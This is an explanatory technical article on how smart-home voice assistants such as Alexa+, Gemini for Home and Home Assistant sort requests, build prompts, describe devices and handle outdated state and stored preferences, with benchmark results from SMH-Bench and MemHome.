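Even "stop" can be difficult to sort, although Tran uses "Alexa, stop" as his example of a request that does not need a language model. If music is playing while the assistant answers a question, "stop" could refer to either. Google changed Gemini in May so that the word could silence the answer and leave the music on. Google was still working on the problem in the autumn, when *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026) covered one update and Keverenge covered another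 that fixed a bug in stopping media.

Apple has said more about where Siri AI handles requests than about how it sorts them. According to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that's profoundly more capable'* (2026), speech recognition produces the text, and a component called the System Orchestrator builds the prompt. At that stage, the system also decides whether a model on the device or one on a server will handle the request. Apple lists two models that run on the device and three that run on servers, including one for images. The larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. The most capable server model is for complex reasoning and tasks that involve using tools.

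Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, called this router central to the system's privacy architecture, according to The Decoder. That seems right, since it determines whether a request leaves the device. Apple has not published the rule the router follows. Apple's June list of supported devices did not include a HomePod (Apple, 2026), so it is unclear how much of this applies to a speaker.

### Giving everything to one model

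Marschalko's prototype had no separate sorter, since GPT-3 returned the request type along with the command. In a modern version, the model receives a list of functions and sorts the request by choosing which to call, if any. It treats the request as a command when it calls a function that switches a device, and as a question about the home when it calls one that reads a device's state. If it calls no function, it only replies in conversation.

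A single model that calls functions works well for requests of more than one type. In one of Google's examples, a person asks in a single sentence for a 20-minute timer, a run of the vacuum cleaner and some relaxing music. The model can call a function for each, while a router that could pick only one handler would miss two of them unless something split the sentence first. The model also receives the whole conversation as input, so follow-ups such as "Add rice" need no separate mechanism.

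The drawback is that every request, even a simple one, has to wait for the model and carry the whole prompt. The music request includes the list of lights, which is the kind of extra information Amazon found harmful. That may matter less with newer models, since Tran says the ones his team started with were much weaker. Products can also combine the designs. Home Assistant sends any request that Assist fails to match to a model that sorts and responds in one step.

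### When the sorting goes wrong

The table below shows five sorting errors in the example home. The lamp name in the last row, "Table Glow", comes from Google's notes for March 2026. That month, Google began using manufacturers' data to recognise that a device with a name like this is a lamp.

| Error | Request | What happens | Would the person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command taken as a question | "Can you turn off the oven?" | The speaker answers that it can, and the oven stays on | Usually, if they listen to the reply |
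| A question taken as a command | "Is the heating on?" | The heating comes on and the speaker replies "The heating is on" | Probably not |
| "In ten minutes" taken as "now" | "Lock the front door in ten minutes" | The door locks at once, perhaps with someone outside | Only if they hear the lock or the reply gives the time |
| A remark taken as a request | "I'm freezing", said to a friend on the phone | The heating goes up | Yes if the speaker replies, otherwise not for a while |
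| A device name taken as a song | "Put on Table Glow" | Music starts, or the speaker cannot find the song, and the lamp stays off | Yes, immediately |

The mistake in the second row is the hardest to notice. The person asked whether the heating was on and the assistant turned it on, but its reply can be the same sentence that would have answered the question. The delay requested in the third row can be lost if the function the model chooses has no time parameter, because the command is still valid without one.

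Amazon, Google and Apple do not appear to have published how often their assistants sort requests wrongly. The nearest figure from a product in use is Xiaomi's count of how often people corrected the chosen action by hand. That count includes only errors that someone noticed and fixed, so it would miss most cases like the heating. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that Google added to its smart displays in May have the same limitation.

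Laboratory tests avoid this because the researchers know the right answer in advance. In *Audio2Tool*, discussed earlier, a small model chose the right function far less often for indirect requests like "I'm freezing" than for short, direct commands, even with a perfect transcript. In an assistant with one model, such a test largely measures sorting. The result suggests errors will concentrate in the loosely worded requests that language models are supposed to make possible, although the strongest current models would surely score higher.

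### What leaves the home

The choice of handler also affects privacy. An Echo sends a recording to Amazon after it detects the wake word. A Home Assistant owner who runs speech recognition at home but uses a cloud model sends text instead of audio, along with any details about the house in the prompt. According to *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), typical cloud designs transmit the commands, a profile of the user and the states of the devices, all tied to an account with an email address.

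Ordinary commands can together reveal a person's routine. In one example, a person asks the assistant at 9 pm to cool the living room and turn on the television, and at 10 pm to check the doors and windows and make the bedroom comfortable. Anyone who sees both requests can infer when that person watches television and goes to bed.

Rausch told TechRadar in *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered* that Alexa+ handles generative tasks in the cloud and encrypts the data in transit. This protects the data from interception, but Amazon's servers still have to read the request to act on it. Apple makes a stronger promise for its own servers, saying that it does not store personal data there, that nobody can access the data, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this.

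A cloud model also needs a working internet connection. AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant* describes Amazon chips in the latest Echo devices that process some speech and audio locally, but Alexa+ still depends on cloud servers for its language models. If the internet fails, Alexa+ can't interpret requests, even if the lamp and speaker still work. In a home with a local matcher and local speech recognition, the four requests in five from the earlier example would still work, provided the devices don't depend on a manufacturer's server.

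According to Oberoi, Google's October update improved how its hubs locally control devices that use Matter, a common standard for connecting home devices. This makes carrying out a request faster and more reliable, but the assistant still fails if the request is never interpreted.

### HomeLLaMA and small local models

An owner who wants an assistant that understands flexible language without the cloud can run a small model at home. Huang and colleagues built such an assistant, HomeLLaMA, on LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They first compared the unmodified model with GPT-4 on a loosely worded command. GPT-4's response covered a full range of relevant devices, while the small model's included only the lights and the music player.

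HomeLLaMA was trained to match commands to devices using about 14,000 examples. GPT-4 produced these by writing variations of 90 popular commands from IFTTT, a service that links devices and apps, and labeling each with the relevant devices. Training took around eight hours on one high-end consumer graphics card. When HomeLLaMA receives a command, it first lists every device that might be relevant in an imaginary, very well-equipped home, then keeps the ones that the user's home has.

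HomeLLaMA then proposes a plan, and nothing happens until the user accepts it. The user can also give advice, such as "Bedside lamp only, please", or reject the plan. After a rejection, HomeLLaMA asks for permission to consult a cloud model, so the user decides which requests go to the cloud. Home Assistant passes a request on when Assist cannot parse it, but HomeLLaMA can also pass on one that it understood and planned badly. However, the user has to confirm every command, which would soon become tiresome when switching on a kitchen light.

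If the user agrees to cloud help, HomeLLaMA does not send the user's profile or the description of the home to the cloud. It removes personal details from the command, mixes the command with invented decoys, and asks the cloud model for a plan for each. It then keeps only the plan for the real command. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 play a curious cloud provider and try to identify the real command. GPT-4 succeeded far less often than the 100% expected without decoys, and adding more decoys made the task harder. But the real command is always in the mixture, so with four decoys a random guess is right one time in five.

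They tested the quality of the plans on 100 commands for which people had listed the relevant devices, with cloud help turned off. The score was

(relevant devices named − irrelevant devices named) / all devices named

A plan that names four devices, three of them relevant, scores (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. HomeLLaMA averaged 0.51 to 0.55 depending on its settings, so roughly a quarter of the devices it named were wrong. It scored higher than two other local assistants and similar to a system using GPT-3.5, but lower than the systems using GPT-4. The score does not penalise omissions, so a plan that names only one of six relevant devices gets a perfect 1, even though leaving devices out was the weakness the training was meant to fix.

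The cloud systems took about 4.97 seconds on average. HomeLLaMA, which runs locally, took slightly longer, though its times varied less. It needed under 16 GB of graphics memory, which an expensive home computer can provide but a smart speaker cannot.

In a survey of 100 volunteers, people were almost as satisfied with the system's plans as with those of a cloud system, and they trusted it more with their privacy. Ten people then used it for 50 exchanges each, and by the end they almost never asked for cloud help. Huang and colleagues think this is because the system had learned their preferences. But the study had no comparison group, so the participants may also have learned what to ask for or become less demanding. The study also left out the step that turns a plan into device commands, so it does not show how often the devices would have done what people asked.

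Small models have improved since LLaMA3. Home Assistant refers its users to a public leaderboard on which recent local models that use 8 GB or more of graphics memory score almost as well as the large cloud models. The leaderboard tests home-control requests, which are typically much narrower than "let the party begin".

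## What the model is told about the home

A language model's only information about the house is what software puts in the prompt or lets it look up. With too few facts, the model has to guess, but too many can overflow the prompt or distract the model, as Amazon found with its list of lights. Home Assistant is a good example because its code is open, so anyone can read the text the model receives.

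### Home Assistant's prompt, part by part

An older version of Home Assistant's code builds the prompt from the parts below. The right-hand column shows what each part contains for the example home, where the speaker is in the kitchen.

| Part | Content for the example home |
|---|---|
| Role | "You are a voice assistant for Home Assistant", then instructions to be truthful, brief and to use plain text |
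| Time | The current time and date |
| Rules for control | Always use a tool to control something; identify a device by its name and kind alone; "Use HassTurnOn to lock and HassTurnOff to unlock a lock" |
| Speaker's room | The speaker is in the kitchen, and general commands such as "turn on the lights" apply to the kitchen |
| Timers | A note that this speaker cannot start timers, included only if that is true |
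| Devices | Each exposed device, with its names, kind, room, current state and some of its settings |

The rule about locks is there because Home Assistant controls locks with its general on and off functions. Without the rule, the model might call the wrong one to unlock the front door.

Owners can rewrite the role instruction, but they usually can't edit the parts Home Assistant adds. A user in the August 2026 forum thread *Voice Assistant, Ollama, prompt* spent days refining a prompt before noticing that Home Assistant was adding several pages to it. Some of the added text contradicted the user's instructions.

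The model also receives the tools it can call, each with a name, a description and a schema. The code leaves out tools for kinds of device the owner has not exposed, so a model in a home with no robot vacuum does not get the vacuum tools. The owner's scripts, which are saved sequences of actions, become tools if they take input and otherwise appear in the list of devices.

Home Assistant has since changed the template. According to *LLM Static Context*, a thread from March 2026, the prompt now lists the exposed devices and their rooms but not their states or the time. The model has to fetch those with a tool. Leaving them out of the prompt lets the computer running the model reuse its work on the text that stays the same. The template still included the sentence about the speaker's room in August.

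Another change lets each integration, the part of Home Assistant that connects it to a particular brand or service, supply its own tools and accompanying prompt text. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, the software assembles these afresh for every request, so two speakers in the same house can get different tools. But the integration doesn't receive the person's words when it supplies the tools, so it could limit oven tools to the kitchen speaker but not to requests that mention the oven.

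### Counting the tokens

For the example home, the current list of devices would look roughly like this. Home Assistant calls the kind of device its "domain".

```
- names: Living-room light
  domain: light
  areas: Living room
- names: Desk lamp
  domain: light
  areas: Study
- names: Desk lamp
  domain: light
  areas: Bedroom
- names: Front door
  domain: lock
  areas: Hall
- names: Oven
  domain: switch
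  areas: Kitchen
- names: Heating
  domain: climate
```

Each entry takes up to about 20 tokens, and the instructions take about 150. The tools take much more. Assuming 12 tools of 150 tokens each, which is a guess at a typical set, the total is

tokens ≈ 150 + 1,800 + 20 × entries in the list

With the six devices, the total is about 2,070 tokens, and the tools make up almost nine-tenths of it. The device list becomes the largest part only when it has more than 90 entries.

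A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Cloud models have large windows, but a larger window needs more memory, which is scarce on a home computer. Home Assistant's *Ollama* describes the integration for Ollama, a program that runs models on the owner's hardware. The integration sets the window to 8,192 tokens by default and allows a minimum of 2,048. The minimum would barely hold the example home, if at all.

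| Entries | Tokens for the list | Estimated total | Share of an 8,192-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 2,070 | 25% |
| 25 | 500 | 2,450 | 30% |
| 94 | 1,880 | 3,830 | 47% |
| 135 | 2,700 | 4,650 | 57% |
| 397 | 7,940 | 9,890 | 121% |

The window must also hold the conversation (up to 20 messages by default) and whatever the tools return. If these take up 1,500 tokens, the list can have about 237 entries.

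One owner's experience fits these estimates. The forum post *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* describes a home with a list of 397 entries and a model with an 8,000-token window. The list filled the window, and the model repeated the list instead of answering. Everything worked after the owner cut the list to 94 entries.

A home can reach such numbers with far fewer than 397 devices because Home Assistant makes a separate entry, or "entity", for each sensor, switch or other function. One heating controller might add entities for a thermostat, a temperature reading and a battery level.

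Home Assistant recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities when experimenting with local models. It warns that smaller models make more mistakes, and a longer list gives them more wrong devices to choose from. Space can't be the main reason for the recommendation, because 25 entities use only about 500 tokens by the estimate above.

### Making the description shorter

The simplest way to shorten the list is to expose fewer devices, which also limits what the assistant is allowed to control. The owner who went from 397 entries to 94 kept groups such as "all lights", so a single entry could cover many lamps. However, the same selection applies to every request. If the owner removes the loft's temperature sensor to save space, the assistant can't say whether the loft is freezing when someone needs to know.

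Retrieval chooses the devices separately for each request. Software can search for the relevant ones and put only those in the prompt, or the model can search for them with a tool. An experienced user in *Voice Assistant, Ollama, prompt* says most people who build such systems find an index better than putting everything in the prompt. According to the 94-entry owner, the same user found that labelling devices so the model could look them up by subject improved the responses "by an order of magnitude", though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

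A search can miss devices that the request depends on. "I'm freezing" has no word in common with "heating", so a search for matching words would not find the heating. A search by meaning probably would, but it might handle "turn off everything except the oven" badly, because the closest match is the oven, which should be left alone. If the search misses a device, the model may tell the person that the device doesn't exist.

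Looking things up also takes time. In *Conversation agent ignoring "Prefer handling locally"*, a user with 54 exposed entities found that Home Assistant's template matcher answered questions such as "Is the garage open?" instantly, while the language model was much slower and sometimes wrong.

A third option is to keep every device but describe each one more briefly. Software can describe the functions of a type of lamp once instead of repeating them for every lamp, and Xiaomi also compresses its device descriptions. But a shorter description may omit a detail that a request needs. The user who started *LLM Static Context* asked for the living-room light to be 20% brighter, but its brightness did not increase. Other values gave more or less random results. The prompt listed the light but not its brightness, which the model did not fetch. Other users suggested instructing the model to call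 the tool for current states before making any relative change.

### Wrong rooms and shared names

The room assigned to a speaker appears in the prompt, and Home Assistant's code also adds it to many of the model's commands as a preferred room. The model cannot see or change this addition.

Suppose the owner of the example home sets up another speaker in the study, then moves it to the bedroom without changing its room in the settings. When someone in the bedroom says "turn on the lights", the lamp in the study comes on. "Turn off the desk lamp" also goes to the study. Using the speaker's room to choose between the two lamps is normally sensible, so nothing indicates an error to the model or the software.

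A speaker that isn't assigned to a room causes less trouble here. The older template then replaces the sentence about the room with an instruction to ask which area the user means if they ask to turn on every device of one kind and there is more than one.

Even telling the model the right room can mislead it. The user in *Voice Assistant, Ollama, prompt* suspects that the sentence about the room is why the model sometimes took "all of the lights" to mean only those in the office, especially when speech recognition missed the word "all". The sentence may also explain why one user's assistant in *LLM Static Context* could not find the dining-room lights when asked aloud to set them to 50%, and sometimes adjusted lights in another room. The same command worked when typed. A request typed in a browser doesn't come from a speaker assigned to a room, so the code would leave the sentence out. Or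 the typed command may have gone to the template matcher, which handled the command correctly when it was spoken.

Only the room distinguishes the two desk lamps in the list. Yet the older template includes advice to identify a device by just its name and kind. If someone says "turn off the desk lamp in the study" and the model follows this advice, it leaves out the room, and the command matches both lamps. The best fix is to give the lamps different names. Home Assistant also accepts alternative names for a device, so the owner could keep "desk lamp" for both and add "Anna's lamp" as a second name for one.

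Home Assistant changed how it handles names in November 2026. The owner now names a thing once, and Home Assistant adds context where that helps (Nijhof, 2026, *2026.11*). Existing names carry over, though dashboards may show them differently (Pragacz, 2026, *Naming things in Home Assistant, shaped by your feedback*). The added context could make a list on a screen clearer, but it doesn't help when a person says only "the desk lamp". The change may also make shared names more common, since owners have less reason to include the room in each name.

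### A whole-home summary or step-by-step queries

*SMH-Bench*, which a team from the appliance maker Midea and several universities released in June 2026, compares two ways of informing the model. Its 1,100 tasks take place in simulated homes of three sizes. Small homes have an average of 5.5 devices and medium homes 35, while the large-home tasks all use the same house with 135 devices. GPT-5 wrote the requests, and the simulator and human reviewers checked them. To pass, a command had to produce the right result and leave every other device unchanged. GPT-5 judged the spoken answers and clarifying questions, and its judgments matched people's on 98% of a sample of 200.

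The team tested 13 models with both methods:

- With the summary, the model received every device, its current state, and the functions and values it accepts. It then had to give its whole answer at once.
- With queries, the model started with only a list of rooms and devices. It used tools to look up states and functions, control devices and set up automations, and it received the result of each call before making the next.

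Home Assistant's current prompt is closer to the second method, although it describes the functions from the start.

The table gives success rates for six of the models, with the summary first and queries second. An automation here is a rule that acts at a set time or when a condition is true.

| Model | All tasks | Ambiguous requests | Automations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% → 85.2% | 72.7% → 92.0% | 70.7% → 64.0% |
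| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% → 84.1% | 61.3% → 91.3% | 68.7% → 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% → 79.6% | 78.0% → 84.7% | 65.3% → 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.5% → 75.5% | 65.3% → 85.3% | 52.0% → 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2% → 64.3% | 47.3% → 69.3% | 25.3% → 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.9% → 56.5% | 44.7% → 72.0% | 24.0% → 21.3% |

Eleven of the 13 models did better with queries, though for some the difference was tiny. The newest versions of these models would probably score higher with both methods.

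Queries helped 12 of the 13 models with ambiguous requests, such as a complaint that a room is too dark. The summary already contained the state of every device, so queries probably helped by letting a model examine the few devices in the relevant room before deciding whether to act or ask. With the summary, a model had to decide immediately, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided wrongly. Almost half of its categorised errors came from asking when it should have acted, or acting when it should have asked.

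The results differed for automations, where seven models did worse with queries than with the summary, five did better, and one scored the same. Setting up a rule means finding the right sensors and devices, writing the condition, and then calling the tool that creates the rule, and a model can make a mistake at any of these steps. In one example, a person wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever a sensor detected someone. The model inspected the sensors one by one, then asked for confirmation because some seemed to be unavailable, and never created the rule. GPT-5.4 left out an automation's conditions 44 times with queries and 26 times with the summary.

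Larger homes were harder with both methods. With the summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 88.9% in small homes to 76.8% in the largest. (These figures come from the paper's full results and match the overall average, but its main text gives 95.3% and 83.8%.) With queries, the rate fell from 90.2% to 78.6%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell much further with the summary, from 55.1% to 26.4%. That drop supports the advice to keep the list short, because the default model in Home Assistant's Ollama integration is of a similar size.

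The best models could still find a single device among 135. With the summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 96.0% of single-device commands in small homes and 93.3% in the largest, but its success rate on commands involving several devices or conditions fell from 94.4% to 66.0%. One such command was to find the two fans running fastest and change their settings, which requires comparing every fan in the house.

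Queries can make this kind of request harder, because the model may have to inspect the devices one by one. In the largest home, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded at 32% of these commands with the summary and 14% with queries. Making too many tool calls accounted for 28.7% of its categorised errors with queries. *SMH-Bench* also describes a model that was allowed ten tool calls to prepare a reception room for guests. It found four lights and used six more calls to inspect devices. When it ran out, it had adjusted one light and had not touched the air conditioning or the music.

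The choice between the methods also depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Turning this off lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's overall success rate by 18.3 points with the summary and by 7.3 points with queries. An assistant that skips written reasoning to save time, as Alexa+ does when it sorts requests, might do better with queries, but each query adds back some of the delay.

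## Outdated and missing information

A state snapshot in the prompt saves the second or more that a live query adds to a request. But a snapshot ages, and the model has no access to anything the software left out of it. Information about the home can fail in five ways, each of which causes a different mistake in the example home:

- An old device state: the snapshot lists the oven as off, but someone has since turned it on at the panel. A resident asks from bed whether the oven is off, and the assistant answers yes.
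- A state never supplied: the prompt lists the living-room light without its brightness. Someone asks for a bit more light, and the model makes up a starting value.
- An old reference: one person asks whether the oven is on. Three minutes later another person says "turn it off", meaning the heating, and the oven goes cold with dinner inside.
- An old preference: while a grandparent was visiting, a resident told the assistant that "warm" means 24°C. The visit is over, but the heating still goes to 24.
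- A wrong time or place: at 10:30 pm someone asks for the oven to come on at five tomorrow. The assistant uses a clock on which it is already the next day, so dinner starts a day late.

### Why Home Assistant took the clock out of the prompt

Home Assistant removed the time and the device states from its prompt because these changing values interfered with prompt caching. A language model has to process every token of the prompt before it can answer, and its result for each token depends on all the tokens before it. Prompt caching stores those results and reuses them for the next request, but only up to the first difference between the two prompts. *Improve local LLM performance with llama.cpp and custom-conversation*, a forum guide to running models at home, gives the example of an old prompt that begins a b c d e f and a new one that begins a b c d e x. The software can reuse its work on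 a to e but has to process x and everything after it.

A clock at the start of the prompt therefore makes caching almost useless. Home Assistant's code from late 2024 put the time, down to the second, before the instructions and the device list. In *Prepending user prompt with the llm.py BASE_PROMPT breaks caching*, issue 134847 in Home Assistant's public tracker, jftkcs complained that this prevented any caching, raised costs and slowed replies. jftkcs worked around it by editing the software to put the date and time at the end. In *Rewrite LLM prompt to support token caching*, hugobloem asked for the time to come later in the prompt and for device states to be sorted by when they were last updated, presumably so that those that change least often would come first.

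Caching can save a lot of time. In the forum guide, moving the clock cut a small Qwen model's response time from around 5 seconds to under 2. Another user in the thread reports that a much larger open model processes prompts at 300 to 800 tokens per second, depending on the software version. At that rate, the example home's prompt, estimated earlier at roughly 2,070 tokens, takes between 2.6 and 6.9 seconds to process without caching. Caching also saves money with cloud models. Apache's *llm_service* places stable text first so that it can be cached, which reduces the price of that text to about 10% of normal. If 2,000 of the 2,070 tokens come from the cache, the prompt costs as much as 270 uncached tokens.

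Device states cause the same problem as the clock, though they change less often. According to a reply in *LLM Static Context*, the tool descriptions usually come after the device list. When one lamp goes from "off" to "on", the model has to process all of those descriptions again, about 1,800 tokens in the example home.

A contributor writes in the llama.cpp thread that he made the change for the clock. *Local OpenAI LLM*, skye-harris's documentation for an add-on, gives caching as the reason. Tools now supply the time and the device states. Civic's *Home Assistant*, a guide to connecting AI assistants to the software, lists these tools as GetDateTime and GetLiveContext.

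The arrangement is probably faster overall, even for requests that need a live query. If each pass through the model takes about 2 seconds with caching, a request with one query takes about 4 seconds, compared with 5 for the uncached prompt. The advantage shrinks in a large home, where the tool returns a long list, and one user in *LLM Static Context* says the call is often slow on his system. More seriously, the model can fail to make the call at all.

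As a compromise, the add-on by skye-harris inserts the date and time just before the person's latest message, after all the text that stays the same. It can present them as a tool result, an earlier assistant message or an earlier user message. Tool results were the most reliable in testing. When the date and time appeared as a user message, some models told the user the time without being asked. Software could insert a few device states in the same place, but it would have to predict which ones the request needs.

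### "Turn up the light by 20%"

Because of this design, the user who started *LLM Static Context* could not get his assistant to brighten his living-room light. Home Assistant's template matcher had no command for changing brightness by a relative amount, so Home Assistant sent his request to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tool for lights accepts only an absolute brightness, such as 60%, so the model needed the current brightness to calculate the new one, but the prompt did not contain it.

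Including the light's state in the prompt would not have given the model its brightness. The user compared the prompt with one from another setup, which did include states, and found only "on" for the light. Home Assistant's *State and state object* explains that a light's state is on or off, and that its brightness is an attribute stored alongside the state. Users in the thread disagreed about whether calling GetLiveContext first would be enough, and one thought the owner would have to write a new tool to supply attributes such as brightness.

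Even with the right reading, "by 20%" has two possible meanings. From 40%, the new brightness is

adding 20 percentage points: 40 + 20 = 60%

increasing by a fifth: 40 × 1.2 = 48%

Either would make the room somewhat brighter, so most people would probably accept both. An outdated reading matters more. If the snapshot contains 70% when the light is really at 40%, adding 20 points gives 90%, and the light more than doubles in brightness. Checking the command against the device's allowed values would not catch this error, because 90% is a valid brightness.

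An assistant can handle requests such as "turn the light off" or "set it to 50%" without knowing the light's current state, but the right command for "brighter", "warmer" or "the other way round" depends on that state.

### How quickly a snapshot goes out of date

A simple model gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose a device changes at random, at an average rate λ, and the snapshot has age τ. The chance that the device has not changed since the snapshot is e^(−λτ), so the chance that the snapshot is out of date is

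P(stale) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

If a device changes 6 times a day and the snapshot is 10 minutes old, λτ is 6 × 10 / 1,440, or about 0.042, and P(stale) is about 4%. If the snapshot covers 40 such devices that change independently, the chance that at least one entry is wrong is 1 − e^(−40λτ), or about 81%.

| Age of the snapshot | One device out of date | At least one of 40 out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.07% | 3% |
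| 1 minute | 0.4% | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 4% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 22% | Over 99.9% |

The last column matters for requests about the whole house, such as "is everything off?". A request about one lamp depends mostly on that lamp's entry.

Devices in real homes often change together. Ten lights go off when someone says "good night", or the lock, lights and heating all change within a minute when a family comes home. If all 40 devices always changed together, the chance of any error in the snapshot would be only 4%, but whenever it was wrong, every entry would be wrong. Real homes fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent changes.

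The rate isn't constant either. If all 6 changes happen during four hours in the evening, a 10-minute-old entry has a 22% chance of being out of date during those hours and almost no chance at 3 am. The evening figure is more relevant because people tend to talk to the assistant when they are also using the house. The formula can also overestimate the chance of an error, because it counts a light that someone has switched off and back on as out of date, although its entry is correct again.

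How old a snapshot gets depends on the design. Home Assistant's code from January 2025 rebuilt the prompt for every message, so the states in it were usually seconds old when the model received them. Software that saves a copy can use much older states. *HA House Status*, a set of instructions for an AI agent, tells the agent to warn the user when its saved snapshot is over 24 hours old. At 6 changes per device a day, almost every device would have changed by then. The agent also makes a live query before it reports on the house, which should limit the harm from an old copy.

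### Live queries and the gap before acting

A live query also returns a snapshot, which may be out of date because the software may not have contacted the device to get it. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* uses the word "snapshot" for a copy of device states that matches the output of GetLiveContext. sixeye's *Device Data*, the documentation for a lighting-control service, describes queries that return the last known state and only then contact the device for an update. It recommends querying twice. An assistant that queries only once could receive a brightness from before someone turned the dimmer.

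Home Assistant marks some doubtful readings. It gives a device it can't reach the state "unavailable", and the attribute `assumed_state` shows that a state is an assumption. An assistant that passes on these warnings can tell the user that it's uncertain whether a lamp is on, instead of confidently giving a wrong answer.

Timestamps can help, but only if the model gets the right one. Home Assistant stores three for each device:

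- `last_changed` is when the state last changed, for example from on to off.
- `last_updated` is when the state or an attribute last changed.
- `last_reported` is when Home Assistant last recorded a report from the device, even if nothing had changed.

If someone turns the living-room dimmer from 40% to 80%, `last_updated` changes, but `last_changed` does not because the light's state is still "on". A model that received only `last_changed` could conclude that nobody had adjusted the light. `last_reported` does not always show whether a reading is fresh. Some integrations do not update it when a device sends the same value again, so an old time can mean either that the value has not changed or that the device has lost its connection.

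Reading a device's state just before acting reduces the risk of using an outdated value but does not remove it. If a light's setting changes 6 times over four evening hours, the chance of a change during a 3-second gap between reading and acting is about 1 in 800. The chance is probably higher when two people are sitting in the same dim room. Suppose the assistant reads a brightness of 40%, and one person turns the dimmer up to 70% while the model is working on the other's request for 20 points more. The assistant then sends 60%, and the room gets darker even though both people wanted it brighter. With scheduled commands, the gap between deciding and acting can last hours.

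A better solution for the dimmer is to send the change itself, "20 points brighter", and let the lamp or its hub do the addition. The model then doesn't need to know the current brightness, and the light in the example above would go from 70% to 90%. The drawback is that repeating the command changes the result. If the lamp carries out the command but its reply gets lost, the software may send the command again, raising the brightness by 40 points in total. Home Assistant lets developers label a tool as "idempotent" when calling it again with the same arguments has no further effect, which is true of setting a light to 60% but not of raising it by 20 points.

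### Old references in conversation

To interpret words like "it" and "that", the assistant must keep the earlier conversation long enough for a follow-up, but not so long that the assistant links "it" to an outdated topic. Home Assistant's January 2025 code set a limit of five minutes from the last exchange, but a conversation could remain available for almost ten. The code deleted old conversations in a cleanup that ran about every five minutes, and it did not check their age when someone resumed one. A conversation just under five minutes old at one cleanup therefore stayed until the next.

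Elapsed time alone is a crude test of whether a reference still applies. Each new exchange restarts the limit, so if someone asks a question every few minutes, the start of the conversation can stay in the history much longer than the limit. A different person may also be speaking. In the oven example, three minutes is well within the limit, and a model that receives only text gets no indication that the voice has changed. A shorter limit would prevent some of these errors but would also remove the context needed for more real follow-ups.

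The conversation can also contain old readings. Home Assistant's earlier code refreshed the device list for each message but kept the assistant's previous replies, so the model could receive a list showing the living-room light at 80%, followed by its own earlier statement that the light was at 40%. One remedy is to keep looked-up information for only one exchange, as the add-on by skye-harris does with notes it retrieves from a database.

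Other faults can be mistaken for lost context. In *What happened to context?*, a user describes an automation that made a speaker ask, "The garage light is still on. Turn it off?" The automation had once handled answers like "yep, do that", which make sense only alongside the question. Those answers stopped working because the microphone was muted. An earlier version of the software had unmuted it automatically to hear the answer, but the new one did not. The user had thought the assistant was losing the question, and another user had suspected a change in the language model.

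### Old preferences and the memory study

Stored preferences can stay in use for months, and users may forget they set them. Google's *Learn more about Ask Home* suggests telling the assistant, "I work from the office on Tuesdays and Thursdays from 9am to 6pm", and later asking whether any packages arrived while the user was at work. If the user's office days later change to Mondays and Wednesdays, the answer will cover the wrong days but still sound reasonable.

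*Trust Your Memory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle stored preferences when they control a home. The researchers work at Midea, the appliance maker that also took part in *SMH-Bench*. They built a test, MemHome, from real users' Chinese-language logs and checked the labels by hand. Each item gives the model a request, recent conversation, a home with about 117 devices on average, and up to four stored memories. The model must change the memory, use a memory to rewrite the request, or ignore the memory. For example, if a user has asked for 25°C whenever the air conditioner comes on, the model should rewrite "turn on the air conditioner" to include 25°C.

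The researchers used 80% of the 1,945 items for training and the remaining 389 for testing. Two language models judged whether each answer matched the correct one, and a third settled disagreements. In a second test, MemHomeLife, the logs average 14.3 exchanges over about 11 days, and the memories change during that time.

The team also trained small Qwen3 models for the task with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Separate judges checked the device and its settings, the logic of the request, and whether the model had wrongly used or saved a memory. The method multiplies their scores of 0 or 1:

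score = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

The researchers multiplied the judges' scores, so one mistake, such as setting the right temperature on the wrong air conditioner, made the combined score zero. When they added the scores instead, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 62.0% to 57.3%. A small additional reward encouraged the model to be confident in the correct type of response.

| Model | Memory not needed (53 items) | Memory needed (220 items) | Memory added or deleted (116 items) | All of MemHome | MemHomeLife |
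|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 78.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5 | 73.6% | 70.0% | 79.3% | 73.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with the new method | 67.9% | 74.5% | 75.9% | 74.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with Mem0, an existing memory system | 52.8% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 58.6% | 45.8% |

(For the trained 8B model on MemHomeLife, the paper's text gives 78.04%, but its full results give 53.33%, which fits the other scores much better.)

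The trained model almost matched the large ones on MemHome, partly because its training included items from the same collection, but it fell well behind them on the longer logs. Even the large models made mistakes on about a quarter of the items where they should have left memory alone, although there were few such items and newer models would probably do better. The scores measure the wording of the answers, so they don't show whether the devices would have responded correctly.

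One of Gemini's errors shows how an old preference can override a new request. The user's stored settings for the living-room air conditioner were dehumidifying mode, 26°C and medium fan speed. After a short exchange about the air conditioner's mode, the user said, "Too hot, turn it down a bit". Gemini replaced this request with the stored settings. If the air conditioner was already set to 25°C, those settings would have raised the temperature.

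In another case, the user asked for the living-room air conditioner because it was stuffy, and later asked for fan mode whenever they said "too stuffy". Gemini saved the rule without specifying the living-room air conditioner, so the memory was incomplete from the start. A user may not notice such an omission until weeks later, when another device responds.

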